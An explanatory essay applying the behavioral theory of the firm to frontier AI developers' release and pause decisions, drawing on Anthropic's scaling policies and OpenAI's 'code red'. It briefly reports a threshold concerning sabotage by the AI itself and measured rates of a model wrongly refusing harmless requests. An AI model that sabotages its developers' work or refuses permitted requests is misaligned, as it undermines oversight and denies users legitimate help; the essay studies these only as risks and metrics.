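# The Behavioral Theory of the Firm and Frontier AI Developers' Decisions to Release or Pause

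## What is the behavioral theory of the firm, and what does it say about AI developers?

The behavioral theory of the firm describes how companies make decisions. Richard Cyert, an economist, and James March, a political scientist, set it out in their 1963 book *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm*, after about ten years of work at the Carnegie Institute of Technology. They modeled a company as a coalition of people with different aims, who can attend to only a few problems at a time and rely heavily on procedures that have worked before. Economists at the time usually modeled a company as a single decision-maker that knows its options and picks the most profitable one.

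Several frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, have published promises to take care if a model turns out to be dangerous. The behavioral theory of the firm bears on whether such a company would actually stop. If it decides as one careful person would, the answer depends on what it values and how large it believes the risk to be. If it decides as Cyert and March thought firms do, the answer also depends on routine matters, such as which team sees the test result, what procedure follows a bad one, and what release date the sales staff have already given to customers. Two companies with the same values and the same evidence could then act differently.

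Cyert and March studied how ordinary businesses set prices and output and divide their budgets. Applying their ideas to AI developers is an inference, and its strength depends on how well the ideas are supported elsewhere and how closely these companies resemble other firms.

### Simon's case against the optimizer

The theory starts from an argument by Herbert Simon, a colleague of Cyert and March who later won the Nobel prize in economics. His 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* lists what a chooser needs in order to be rational in the economist's sense. The chooser must have a set of alternatives and a set of possible outcomes, and must know the value V(s) of every outcome s and the probability P_a(s) that s will follow each alternative a. The usual rule is then to pick the alternative with the highest expected value, which is the sum of V(s) × P_a(s) over all outcomes. A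 company that decides by this rule is a single optimizer, meaning one decision-maker who weighs all the options and takes the best.

These demands are severe because the chooser has to foresee every outcome and rank all outcomes on one consistent scale. Simon saw "a complete lack of evidence" that people perform such computations in choices of any complexity, though he conceded that the unconscious might be better at it than the conscious mind. He used chess as an example. A sequence of sixteen moves in the middle game, eight by each player, allows roughly 10²⁴ legal variations. By looking only for a clearly winning position, Simon could cut the lines he had to examine to fewer than a hundred in two games he tried.

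That shortcut is the core of his alternative. The chooser sorts outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, examines options one after another, and takes the first that is good enough. Simon later named this satisficing. His main illustration is a person selling a house who regards $15,000 as acceptable and receives offers one at a time. The optimal acceptance price for each day is the price the seller can expect if the house stays unsold that day and the seller sets the best possible acceptance prices afterwards. Calculating it requires knowing the probability of every offer on every later day. A seller without that knowledge starts with a high acceptance price and adjusts it as offers come in.

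Psychologists call the line between satisfactory and unsatisfactory the aspiration level. Simon proposed the "vague principle" that this level rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find. Later researchers wrote formulas for how a firm's own past results and those of its rivals change the level. A chooser who finds nothing satisfactory can also keep the standard and look for options nobody had considered, and Simon described choosers who do more of this as more persistent. After a failed test, an organization with a safety standard can likewise either improve its safeguard or weaken its standard.

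Simon anticipated the objection that satisficing is only optimizing with search costs included. He accepted that there would be an optimal amount of searching if choosers could measure search costs and pay-offs in the same units, but argued that they generally do not know those costs and have no weights for comparing one kind of pay-off with another. His argument seems more convincing for new and rare decisions than for repeated ones, where experience can supply the missing numbers. A developer judging whether an unfamiliar ability could lead to a catastrophe has little such experience.

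Simon's paper also extends its account from individuals to firms. Members of a group may value the outcomes of a decision differently, and no single scale ranks those outcomes for everyone. Simon's rule for this case is to set a minimum pay-off for each member and accept any option that meets every minimum, so the members don't have to agree on what the group as a whole is trying to maximize.

### The firm as a coalition

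Cyert and March based their theory of the firm on this idea. They set out to improve economists' models of pricing in industries with few sellers, and concluded that unresolved conflict is a normal condition of organizations. Augier (2009), in *Cyert, March, and the Carnegie School*, quotes their view that goals emerge from "a continuous bargaining-learning process" and need not be consistent. Managers, workers, shareholders and suppliers all belong to the coalition, and they make different demands concerning steady production, inventory, market share, sales and profit. Four concepts describe how the coalition still manages to act.

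Cyert and March called one of the theory's concepts quasi-resolution of conflict. Members of the firm's coalition agree on a few minimum requirements and attend to them one at a time, without settling their disagreements. In a furniture company, the sales staff want full warehouses so that no customer has to wait, while the finance staff want as little money as possible tied up in unsold furniture. The coalition sets a delivery target and a spending limit instead of calculating the best level of stock, as an optimizer would. It builds up stock in the months when customers complain and runs it down when the bank complains.

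Uncertainty avoidance means that firms arrange their affairs so that they don't need to forecast. For example, a bakery that can't predict what flour will cost next spring signs a one-year, fixed-price contract. A single optimizer might sign the same contract as insurance, so distinguishing the two accounts requires knowing whether anyone at the bakery first estimated the likely range of flour prices. Cyert and March expected that usually no one had made such an estimate.

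A firm normally looks for something new because it has a problem. This is called problemistic search. It starts when performance falls below a target, and managers look first close to the visible problem. Suppose a chain of shops misses its sales target for the month. Its managers look at that month's advertising and at the branches that sold least. They wait until remedies there have failed before asking whether customers have moved to the internet, and they stop looking once sales are back on target. The managers of a chain that meets its targets may therefore never ask whether customers are moving to the internet.

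The remaining concept, organizational learning, covers how firms change their targets and procedures with experience. Levitt and March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, restated the basic mechanism, in which a firm becomes more likely to reuse a routine after it meets a target and less likely after it misses one. They added that the underlying process remained largely unspecified. A hotel that takes five percent more bookings than it has rooms, and turns no guest away all summer, will probably do the same next summer. Its managers will draw the same lesson whether their estimate was sound or they were lucky, because the mechanism depends on results.

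Over time, the firm turns these lessons into standard operating procedures, set ways of handling a type of situation, including who hears of it, who decides and what happens by default. Augier describes these procedures as the firm's store of experience, made up of solutions that once worked and that people easily reuse when a similar problem comes up. Procedures change through the same search and learning, so they change mostly after somebody has become dissatisfied. Cyert and March also included organizational slack in the theory, meaning the resources a firm has beyond what its current operations need. Slack helps the firm get through a bad year and lets members of the coalition keep demands that would otherwise conflict.

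These concepts are precise enough to program. Cyert and March included a model of two competing firms in their book, and *Extending the Cyert-March Duopoly Model* later used it to compare firms that differed only in the decision method used in one routine. The comparison covered all four concepts as well as profit, price, market share and cost. Such a simulation can show what the assumptions imply, but field evidence is needed to tell whether real firms satisfy them.

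Many economists thought this research was irrelevant. In his 1978 Nobel lecture, Simon recalled that Edward Mason, Fritz Machlup and Milton Friedman had placed it outside economics proper. Mason, commenting on a 1952 survey of the research, asked whether it had contributed much to economic analysis. The question is still reasonable, because a theory with coalitions, targets and procedures has many more parts than one with a single optimizer, and the extra parts are worth having only if they lead to different and better predictions.

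### Two accounts of one decision

Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, made the contrast between the two accounts famous by applying both to the same event. In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and President Kennedy responded with a naval blockade. Allison (1969) explained that choice in several ways in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, and followed it with the book *Essence of Decision* in 1971.

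The rational-actor model treats a government as one person with goals. To explain an action, the analyst looks for the purpose it served best. On this reading, Kennedy's advisers considered six options, from doing nothing to invasion, and chose the blockade because it showed firmness while leaving the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, time and room to retreat.

Allison's organizational-process model, which borrows openly from Simon and from Cyert and March, treats a government as a loose alliance of large organizations. Each has its own procedures, and what the government does is mostly the output of those procedures. Leaders choose among the programs that exist; they can "substantially disturb, but not substantially control" what the organizations do. The analyst therefore explains today's action by finding out what the organizations were already doing or had prepared to do yesterday, and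 predicts that tomorrow will differ only a little. (A further model, about bargaining among officials, matters less here.)

The air strike option shows the difference. Most of the advisers, Kennedy included, at first preferred a small "surgical" strike on the missile sites. They left the details to the Air Force, whose planners started from an existing plan for massive military action against Cuba. The planners proposed bombing the missile sites together with storage depots, airports and, in deference to the Navy, the artillery facing the American base at Guantánamo. The number of flights and the likely casualties bewildered the advisers. The attack was so large partly because American manuals classified the Soviet missiles as "mobile", so the planners assumed that they had to bomb widely to be sure of hitting them. Closer study in the second week established that moving and reassembling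 the missiles took six days. By the time officials had reclassified them as "movable", drawn up detailed plans for a small strike and added it to the list of options, the blockade was under way.

In the rational-actor reading, the leaders considered a surgical strike and rejected it, partly because nobody could guarantee that it would destroy every missile. Allison argued that they never had a properly examined surgical strike to consider during the week they made their choice. An existing plan and a label in a manual had already shaped their options. He made the same point about the Russian Tsar in 1914, who could order full mobilization or none because his army had no procedure for a partial one.

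Allison himself described the propositions of the organizational model as tendencies that hold "more or less", and offered his accounts of the Cuban missile crisis more as a source of hypotheses than as a test of them. Later critics were harsher. Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, examined the internal logic of each model and concluded that all of them needed substantial reformulation. Bernstein, in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, reviewed the book's 1999 revised edition and contended that it neither explained the crisis nor fixed the conceptual problems of the first edition. The missile crisis is therefore poor proof that organizations behave as Allison supposed. It is still a good illustration of what an analyst would have to look for, and of how a leader's choice can be sensible given the available options even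 though people lower in the organization determined most of its content.

### What an AI developer decides

A frontier developer makes at least four separate decisions about a model. It decides whether to start a training run, the long and expensive computation in which the model learns from data. During the run it decides, if only by default, whether to continue. Once the model is usable, the developer decides whether its own staff may use it, for instance to write code or do research, and whether to release it to customers or the public. A danger can appear at any of these points, and different people may have to act on it each time.

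Many developers have published safety frameworks, policies that set out in advance which safeguards a model requires, depending on what it can do. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. These frameworks center on capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must strengthen safeguards or stop. A threshold might concern how much a model could help someone with little training make a biological weapon. A stop can be a training pause, in which the developer halts work on a model or starts it late, or a release hold, in which the developer keeps back a finished model or restricts who may use it. The stops of 2026 allow a first comparison of the theory with what developers did.

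If a developer acted as a single optimizer, it would treat a model reaching a threshold as new information. It would revise its estimate of the risk, compare all its options again, and stop if stopping had the highest expected value, regardless of its routines.

The following points are inferences from the behavioral theory. A developer's safety framework looks like a quasi-resolution of conflict, because researchers, sales staff, security staff and investors can all accept a list of minimum requirements without agreeing on how much risk is worth how much revenue. A written threshold also lets them avoid estimating the probability of a disaster, which is uncertainty avoidance. If a model fails a test, the theory suggests that the developer will look for a fix close to the failure, such as a filter or another round of training that brings the result within the requirement, well before anyone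 reconsiders whether to build the model. Each release without visible harm should also make the developer more likely to reuse the procedure behind it, even if the procedure worked only by luck.

Allison's example of the Tsar also suggests that a developer has more options if it has already worked out how to release a model to a few selected customers, or how to halt a training run and resume it later without losing the work. A developer without these procedures would have to invent them under pressure. If it has rehearsed only a full launch, it may in practice have to choose between that and not launching at all, even if everyone involved in the decision would prefer something in between.

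The behavioral theory of the firm describes how companies make decisions, but it doesn't settle what an AI developer ought to do. Simon thought his definitions of rational choice might help people choose better as well as describe how they choose. Cyert and March's project was narrower, and Augier calls the result "an empirical theory rather than a normative one". If the theory predicts that a company will go ahead because its launch is a week away, that doesn't excuse the company. Likewise, a stop that a procedure triggers automatically may still be a mistake. People who want developers to pause much earlier and people who think they pause too readily can use the same predictions.

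## When does a developer that satisfices judge a model safe enough?

A developer that satisfices judges a model safe enough once it meets the developer's own safety standard. The developer doesn't then consider whether a safer version would be worth a longer wait.

Wall (2021), in *Modeling Managerial Search Behavior based on Simon's Concept of Satisficing*, turned Simon's procedure into a computer program and had to add a rule for giving up. If managers in the program find nothing satisfactory after examining a certain number of options, they stop for the time being. Next time, they lower their aspiration level, examine more options, or do both.

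For an AI developer, the options are different ways of releasing a model. Suppose the developer has minimum standards s\*, r\* and c\* for safety, revenue and capability, and expects release plan x to produce results S(x), R(x) and C(x). It takes the first plan it examines for which S(x) ≥ s\*, R(x) ≥ r\* and C(x) ≥ c\*.

Suppose a developer requires its filter to block at least 99 percent of dangerous requests in testing and its model to earn at least $2 billion in the first year. Plan A uses the existing filter, blocks 99.1 percent and should earn $3 billion. Plan B adds another filter, blocks 99.9 percent and should earn $2.9 billion because the launch slips by two weeks. A satisficer that looks at Plan A first launches it and never works out Plan B. An optimizer would compare the two, and might well give up $100 million to let through one ninth as many dangerous requests. But satisficing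 can also be more cautious. If Plan C blocks 98.9 percent and should earn $10 billion, the satisficer rejects it, while the optimizer might decide that the extra revenue outweighs the slightly weaker filter. The satisficer trades one goal against another only when no plan it has found meets every standard.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) contains a rule close to satisficing. If the company needed temporary safeguards, it would choose, from those that met its safety criteria, whichever changed the customer's experience least, without giving weight to any extra safety. The rule isn't pure satisficing, because the company promised to look for the least disruptive option rather than take the first acceptable one.

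A plan can also fail for reasons unrelated to safety. In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) used earlier literature, an incident database and a survey of practitioners to examine why organizations abandon AI systems. Ethical concerns were one of six groups of reasons. The others covered reasons such as cost, technical trouble and changed priorities. Their cases cover AI systems in general, so they are weak evidence of how often a frontier developer drops a model.

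There is reasonably good evidence that individuals satisfice. Wall cites an experiment by Caplin and colleagues that found considerable support for the idea that people search through options sequentially and stop when they reach a satisfactory result. Organizations may behave less steadily. In Wall's simulations, when managers' decisions depended more heavily on one another, aspiration levels swung up and down and sometimes fell below zero, which means a manager would accept a change that made results worse.

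### One goal at a time

Cyert and March call the habit of taking up conflicting goals in turn "sequential attention to goals." For example, customers might complain that a model refuses harmless questions about medicine, so the product team has engineers loosen the filter. Two months later, a journalist gets dangerous instructions out of the model, and the safety team has them tighten it again. Each team has gotten its way in turn, but nobody has decided how many harmless questions the model may wrongly refuse to prevent one dangerous answer.

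Developers measure both kinds of error. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 reports that the model responded harmlessly to 98.43 percent of clearly harmful requests, compared with 98.96 percent for the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7. New safeguards closed most of that gap. In separate tests, Opus 4 wrongly refused 0.07 percent of harmless requests, compared with 0.45 percent for Sonnet 3.7. A developer that satisfices only has to set an acceptable level for each rate, without deciding how to trade one off against the other as an optimizer would.

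This arrangement works while the company meets all its standards. In "Safe or Profitable? The Pursuit of Conflicting Goals" (2019), Vibha Gaba and Henrich Greve of the business school INSEAD studied what happens when airlines don't meet all of theirs. An airline that replaces a model of aircraft after an accident often sells the old planes at a discount and buys their replacements at a premium, so safety and profit conflict, at least in the short run. As they explain in INSEAD Knowledge's *How Airlines Manage Conflicts Between Profits and Safety*, they combined data on airlines' fleets with accident records from around the world. They counted only accidents that left an aircraft permanently unfit to fly, and looked at how many aircraft the airlines then sold.

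Among airlines with better-than-average safety records, those with low profits increased their aircraft sales by 55 percent after such an accident, and those with high profits by 29 percent. Among airlines with worse-than-average records, the less profitable ones were 50 percent more likely to sell than the more profitable ones. Unfavorable press coverage of an aircraft model also made less profitable airlines more inclined to sell, though it had less effect than accident rates.

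The richer airlines did not spend more on safety after a crash than the weaker ones did. Gaba and Greve suggest this is because managers who miss their targets start to worry about whether the firm will survive, and prioritize the goal that survival seems to depend on most. A scandal that a profitable airline can survive might put a weak one out of business.

Less profitable airlines are not necessarily safer, though. In INSEAD's *Less profitable airlines are more safety conscious than highly profitable ones*, Greve pointed out that top executives decide on aircraft sales and know what another accident would mean, while managers further down may cut costs in ways that slightly reduce safety. Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University studied accidents instead of aircraft sales. According to Dawn's *Less safety conscious firms* (2015), he found that large US airlines between 1990 and 2007 had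 the most accidents when they were hitting their profit targets, and fewer when they were well above or well below them. The absolute risks were tiny, and Madsen told his university that airlines in rich countries are "almost incomprehensibly safe". Both studies count against the idea that a firm's attention to safety rises steadily with its profits.

Applying Gaba and Greve's result to AI developers is an inference, and it depends on which failure executives fear more. Airlines know that crashes can ruin them. If a developer's leaders think the same about a serious misuse of their model, financial trouble should make them more careful after a warning. But if they think they are more likely to fail by falling behind a competitor, financial trouble should make them less careful by the same mechanism.

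### After a failed test

Suppose a model fails a safety test a few weeks before its launch. The theory implies an order in which the developer will look for solutions, though this order is again an inference rather than an observed pattern.

Because search begins close to the visible problem, staff first rerun the test in case it was at fault. If the result stands, they patch the model with further training or a filter. If the patch falls short, they restrict access, perhaps by blocking one subject or admitting only selected customers. These remedies preserve both the launch and the safety standard. Next, somebody asks whether the standard was meant to cover this case. The developer stops only when reinterpretation fails too, because stopping means missing the revenue standard and reopening disputes that the list of minimum requirements had set aside.

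Anthropic had written part of such a sequence into version 2.2 of its policy. If a model required stronger safeguards that the company couldn't implement at once, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of the policy, could approve quicker measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some answers or using a weaker model for certain subjects. If those measures were not enough, the company would withdraw the model or, if the problem was security, delete its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic expected that it would rarely need these stronger restrictions. A separate rule required it to pause training of any model at least as capable until the required security was in place.

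The policy also left room for reinterpretation. Where its wording was unintentionally ambiguous, the chief executive or the Responsible Scaling Officer decided what it meant, and the company would try to clarify the text in the next update. These two people also decided whether a model met the standard and proposed changes to the standard, which the board of directors had to approve.

A developer can have good reason to reinterpret a safety standard, because the first version may be wrong. In its list of policy revisions, Anthropic (2026) reports finishing a round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. The company then extended the interval to six months, arguing that the shorter one led to rushed testing and that the extra days had improved the results. The extension is consistent with both Simon's falling aspiration level and sensible learning. Knowing whether staff had objected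 to the three-month interval before they missed the deadline would help distinguish the two.

### Anthropic's decisions of May 2025

Claude Opus 4 was the first model that Anthropic released under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of safeguards against misuse of a model and theft of its weights. One threshold for ASL-3 was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had to treat a model as having crossed this threshold unless it could show that the model was sufficiently far below it.

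In one test, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet averaged 25 percent, and those who also had Opus 4 with its safeguards removed averaged 63 percent. Anthropic calculated this as a 2.53-fold improvement. It had decided that an improvement of up to 2.8-fold kept the risk acceptable and that 5-fold or more meant significant additional risk. A developer applying these limits mechanically would have passed the model on this test.

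Anthropic instead considered the result too close to rule out the danger. Results on other tests were mixed. The model scored 0.83 on one long virology task, above the 0.80 that counted as evidence for ASL-3, and 0.72 on another, in a middle zone that called for more evaluation. It beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, well short of the 27 that would have caused concern. The company concluded that it could not "clearly rule out" the need for ASL-3 and released Opus 4 with the stricter safeguards. Anthropic clearly relied on judgment as well as test scores, since it released the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 under the older, weaker standard even though that model improved people's scores by 1.70 times and landed in the middle zone on both virology tasks.

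In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, said that under such uncertainty "we want to bias towards caution". Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* added that launching the protections early let the company develop and refine them before it needed them, and that it might remove them if further testing cleared the model.

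This is satisficing with the burden of proof on showing that the model is safe. An optimizer would do the same if the safeguards cost little compared with the possible harm, and Anthropic described the extra computing cost of its new filters as moderate. Anthropic's preparation fits the behavioral theory less well. Problemistic search should start after a failure, but Anthropic published plans for these safeguards in October 2024, before it had a model that called for them.

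The company's other decision that month is harder to interpret. On May 14, eight days before it released Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the range of threats that ASL-3 security had to withstand. The previous version excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new one excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" insiders, which Anthropic defined as anyone who had, or could request, access to systems that process model weights.

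Anthropic called this a minor revision. It reasoned that misuse by amateurs required many people to get hold of an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the filters than through theft. The few employees able to steal the weights therefore hardly changed the risk. Its other ASL-3 threshold concerned models that could automate the work of a junior AI researcher. There, Anthropic worried about sabotage by the AI itself, which generally didn't depend on theft.

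Critics replied that the definition depended on access, not skill, so it might cover a large share of the technical staff. The standard still promised protection against criminal groups, which commonly break in by taking over an employee's account. The timing also led the critics to suspect that Anthropic's security had failed the old standard and that the company had lowered the standard so that it could comply. They conceded that it might have complied throughout, for instance by using temporary measures. One employee replied online that the company's security seemed to them broadly in line with the letter and spirit of ASL-3.

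The public evidence doesn't settle whether the old standard was failing or just poorly written. The timing is weaker evidence of bad faith than it looks, because people who attend to one problem at a time will examine a standard closely only when a model is about to need it. They would then find honest mistakes and inconvenient requirements at the same time. This also gives outsiders a reason to check the standard earlier, when no launch depends on the answer.

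Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* raised a different complaint, that Anthropic had not kept its 2023 promise to define the next level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3. The company replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that the current one did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Both were partly right. Version 2.2 contained those thresholds, and Anthropic had tested Opus 4 against them, but the company had dropped its promise to specify the next level's tests in advance and had not yet described the ASL-4 safeguards. The 2026 rewrite loosened the policy further by turning some of the company's unilateral commitments into recommendations for the whole industry, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains.

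### Disagreement inside the companies

Anthropic builds some disagreement into its procedure. For Opus 4, one team tested the model and wrote a report, a second team wrote a critique of it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer received both. Staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, and in 2026 the company added a way for them to ask informally whether something might be a breach.

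*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), a report for the news site Axios, describes a dispute that goes beyond compliance. More than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates described unreleased models that were far more powerful than the public ones and that the companies had struggled to make safe enough to release. Some people wanted to keep future models for internal use only, while others wanted to stop training new ones. Employees feared that executives would choose profit over safety, and several thought that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. The sources are anonymous, and their number doesn't show how common these views are among thousands of staff.

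Keeping a model inside the company is an easy compromise for a coalition. Safety staff avoid a public release, researchers keep their most capable tool, and nobody has to agree on how dangerous the model is. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company had delayed the initial training of a recent model to allow for more security. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

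The employees' fear is in effect a prediction about which goal a company will put first when it can't meet all its standards at once. Gaba and Greve argue that this depends on which failure the executives believe the company could not survive. If executives take the dangers less seriously than their staff do, they will also be slower to see a safety failure as a threat to the company's survival.

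## How do rivals shape the standard a developer sets itself?

Rivals' models help determine when a developer thinks it is falling behind, and rivals' safeguards can affect how much caution it demands of itself. Many studies examine how firms react to falling behind. The evidence about safety standards comes mostly from developers' own policies, several of which now mention competitors.

### Measuring success

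A firm that judges itself by its own record has a historical aspiration. Researchers usually model this as a weighted average of the previous aspiration level and the previous result:

Hₜ = a × Hₜ₋₁ + (1 − a) × Pₜ₋₁

H is the aspiration level, P is performance, t is the current period, and a is a number between 0 and 1. A firm with a high a changes its expectations slowly. A firm that judges itself by others has a social aspiration, which is the average of the latest results R₁ to Rₙ of n comparable rivals:

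Sₜ = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ) / n

The gap is the firm's performance minus its aspiration level, so a negative gap means failure.

Suppose a developer aimed for 70 points on a coding benchmark last year and scored 80. If a, the weight on its previous target, is 0.6, it now aims for 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 80 = 74. Its new model scores 81, 7 points above that target. But its three rivals have scored 82, 85 and 88, so the model is 4 points below the social aspiration, which is their average of 85. If the weakest rival then releases a model that scores 94, the average rises to 89 and the shortfall doubles to 8 points, although the developer's own model hasn't changed.

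Cyert and March combine a firm's old aspiration, its own results and its rivals' results into a single weighted average. Many later studies keep the historical and social levels separate, because a firm can be above one and below the other. Researchers often choose the weight a by trying several values and keeping the one that best fits their data, so the formula describes past behavior better than it predicts what a particular company will do next. The result also depends on which rivals are included. If the developer in the example had compared itself only with the best of its original rivals, it would have been 7 points short instead of 4.

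### What firms do when they fall short

The theory predicts that problemistic search makes a firm more willing to change, including in risky ways. A firm performing above its aspiration level mostly carries on as before.

In papers from 1987 and 1992, James March and Zur Shapira argued that managers who miss a target tend to take more risk to reach it, but if the firm comes close to ruin, their attention may shift from the target to survival and they become more careful. A restaurant that misses its sales target might try an expensive new menu, but an owner who can barely pay next month's rent is more likely to stick with the dishes that sell. Gaba and Greve's explanation of how airlines respond to crashes relies on the same shift of attention.

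Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton had predicted a different response in 1981, which they called threat rigidity. They argued that people under threat consider less information, leaders take more control, and the organization falls back on what it already does well. This can help against a familiar threat but does harm in a new situation. A cautious AI developer would delay a risky release, whereas a rigid one would keep to its usual release routine even if that routine had become dangerous.

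The basic prediction went largely untested for thirty years. According to INSEAD's *Performance is Not a Predictor of Change* (2020), Greve realized in 1993 that he could test it with radio station data he had gathered for an unrelated dissertation. His best-known paper on the subject, *Performance, Aspirations, and Risky Organizational Change* (1998), examined whether American stations changed format, for instance from rock to country music, which risks losing existing listeners. It measured performance by audience share. Stations became less likely to change format as their share rose relative to their aspiration levels. This probability fell more steeply above the aspiration level than below it, so success seems to have discouraged change more strongly than failure encouraged it.

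*Low Performance, Firm Size, and Factory Expansion in the Shipbuilding Industry* (Audia and Greve, 2006) reviewed other evidence that failing firms take more risk and described it as still "relatively rare." Most studies had estimated one average effect across all firms, which can't show whether failing firms take more risk or successful firms take less. Audia and Greve estimated the two effects separately in a study of shipbuilders and found that poor performance made small firms less willing to expand their factories. In large firms, it either had no effect or made expansion more likely. That fits March and Shapira's account, since a small firm usually has less to fall back on and is closer to ruin.

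Another problem, according to Kacperczyk (2015), is that many studies treat risk and change as one response to poor performance. This assumption comes from psychological research on how individuals react to losses, and it may not hold for organizations. An AI developer can change its plans without taking more risk, for example by postponing a launch to add a safeguard. It can also take more risk by keeping the same schedule and tests while its models become more dangerous.

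Researchers have used meta-analyses, which combine the statistics of many studies, to try to reconcile the conflicting results. Kotiloglu, Chen and Lechler (2021), in *Organizational responses to performance feedback*, covered 113 studies and suggest that most of the conflict disappears once researchers distinguish between kinds of feedback, kinds of action and the conditions a firm is in. *Understanding Heterogeneity in the Performance Feedback* used 263 estimates from 156 studies and also found that the response depends on the context and on which outcome researchers measure. This literature gives some reason to expect that a developer will react when it falls behind, but much less reason to expect any particular reaction, such as weaker safety testing.

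### OpenAI's "code red"

On November 18, 2025, Google released Gemini 3, which beat OpenAI's models on many benchmarks. About two weeks later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" in a memo to staff, The Information and The Wall Street Journal reported. He told employees to focus on making ChatGPT faster, more reliable and more personal. The company postponed work on advertising, AI agents for shopping and health, and an assistant called Pulse. Altman also encouraged temporary transfers between teams and set up a daily call for the people responsible for improving ChatGPT.

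OpenAI was doing well by its own past standards. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, and Altman later told CNBC that Gemini 3 had hurt the company's figures less than he had feared. The alarm therefore seems to have come more from the comparison with Google than from any large loss of customers, as in the benchmark example. A single optimizer could have reacted the same way, though, because a rival's better model is a reason to expect losses later. Google's managers had declared their own "code red" three years earlier, after ChatGPT came out, according to The New York Times.

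How OpenAI responded fits the behavioral theory a little better than the fact that it responded. The company searched for improvements close to the visible problem, in the product people were comparing with Gemini. But the response also looks like threat rigidity, since leaders tightened control and the company set aside newer projects for the product it knew best. Search and rigidity are hard to tell apart in a single case.

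OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.2, on December 11. Fidji Simo, who ran the company's applications business, told reporters that the extra resources had helped but were not the reason the model came out that week. The reported changes concerned the product's quality, not its safety tests. The episode is therefore evidence that a rival can redirect a developer's attention within days, but not that OpenAI became less careful.

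### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first safety policy, from September 2023, made little allowance for rivals. According to GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic allowed itself to loosen the rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

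By version 2.2, of May 2025, Anthropic had a broader exception. It might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so put the world at serious risk. It reasoned that this would add little to the total risk. If it lowered them, it promised to acknowledge how dangerous AI systems had become, including its own, and to press the US government to regulate them.

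Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) made rivals' behavior central to the standard the company set itself. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would determine how fast AI advanced, and the careful ones would no longer be in a position to study how to make it safe. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic also said its previous policy had applied regardless of what other developers did. That description omits the exception in version 2.2.

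Anthropic gave other reasons in the post announcing the change. It said that tests had often failed to show clearly whether a model had passed a threshold, and that the US government had been slow to act on AI safety. It also thought that a single company might be unable to implement the safeguards for later levels. For example, the research organization RAND considered it "currently not possible" to protect a model against top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers. Anthropic said it could have defined the later levels so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

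The rewrite resembles Simon's falling aspiration level, because Anthropic expected to miss a standard and replaced it before that happened. A single optimizer would also revise a plan after learning it was unworkable, so the change alone doesn't favor either account. The wording of the new standard is more informative, because Anthropic wanted commitments that were "difficult but still achievable" and so set them partly by what it could do, not only by how much risk was acceptable.

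Some of Anthropic's plans still apply whatever competitors do, including keeping protections at least as strong as the ASL-3 safeguards it introduced in 2025. An appendix adds promises that depend on what rivals do, mostly about "highly capable" models, which could replace or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams.

| What Anthropic would have to know | What it promises |
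|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one. | It will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. | It will delay as needed until it matches or exceeds those competitors' overall reduction of risk. |
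| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. | It will make a significant effort to match the safeguard, but won't necessarily delay. |

The formula for a social aspiration uses the average of rivals' standards, but these promises don't. The promise to match competitors' safety depends on the least careful of them. If Anthropic has three close competitors and two have excellent safeguards but the third is careless, Anthropic is released from the promise. A single careful competitor can oblige Anthropic only to make an effort. The company also has to judge what its competitors are doing, and it conceded that it will often lack the information to know whether a scenario applies.

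Version 3.0 makes it harder for managers to use rivals as an excuse. If the company justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that other developers' systems are dangerous anyway, it must publish a comparison with those developers. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board's members, must then explicitly approve the report. Other reports need approval only from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

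Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. Version 3.1, in April, clarified that the company might pause even when the appendix did not require it. Version 3.2 gave the trust power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers, and version 3.3 revised the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps the language on pausing, under which the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026 (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026).

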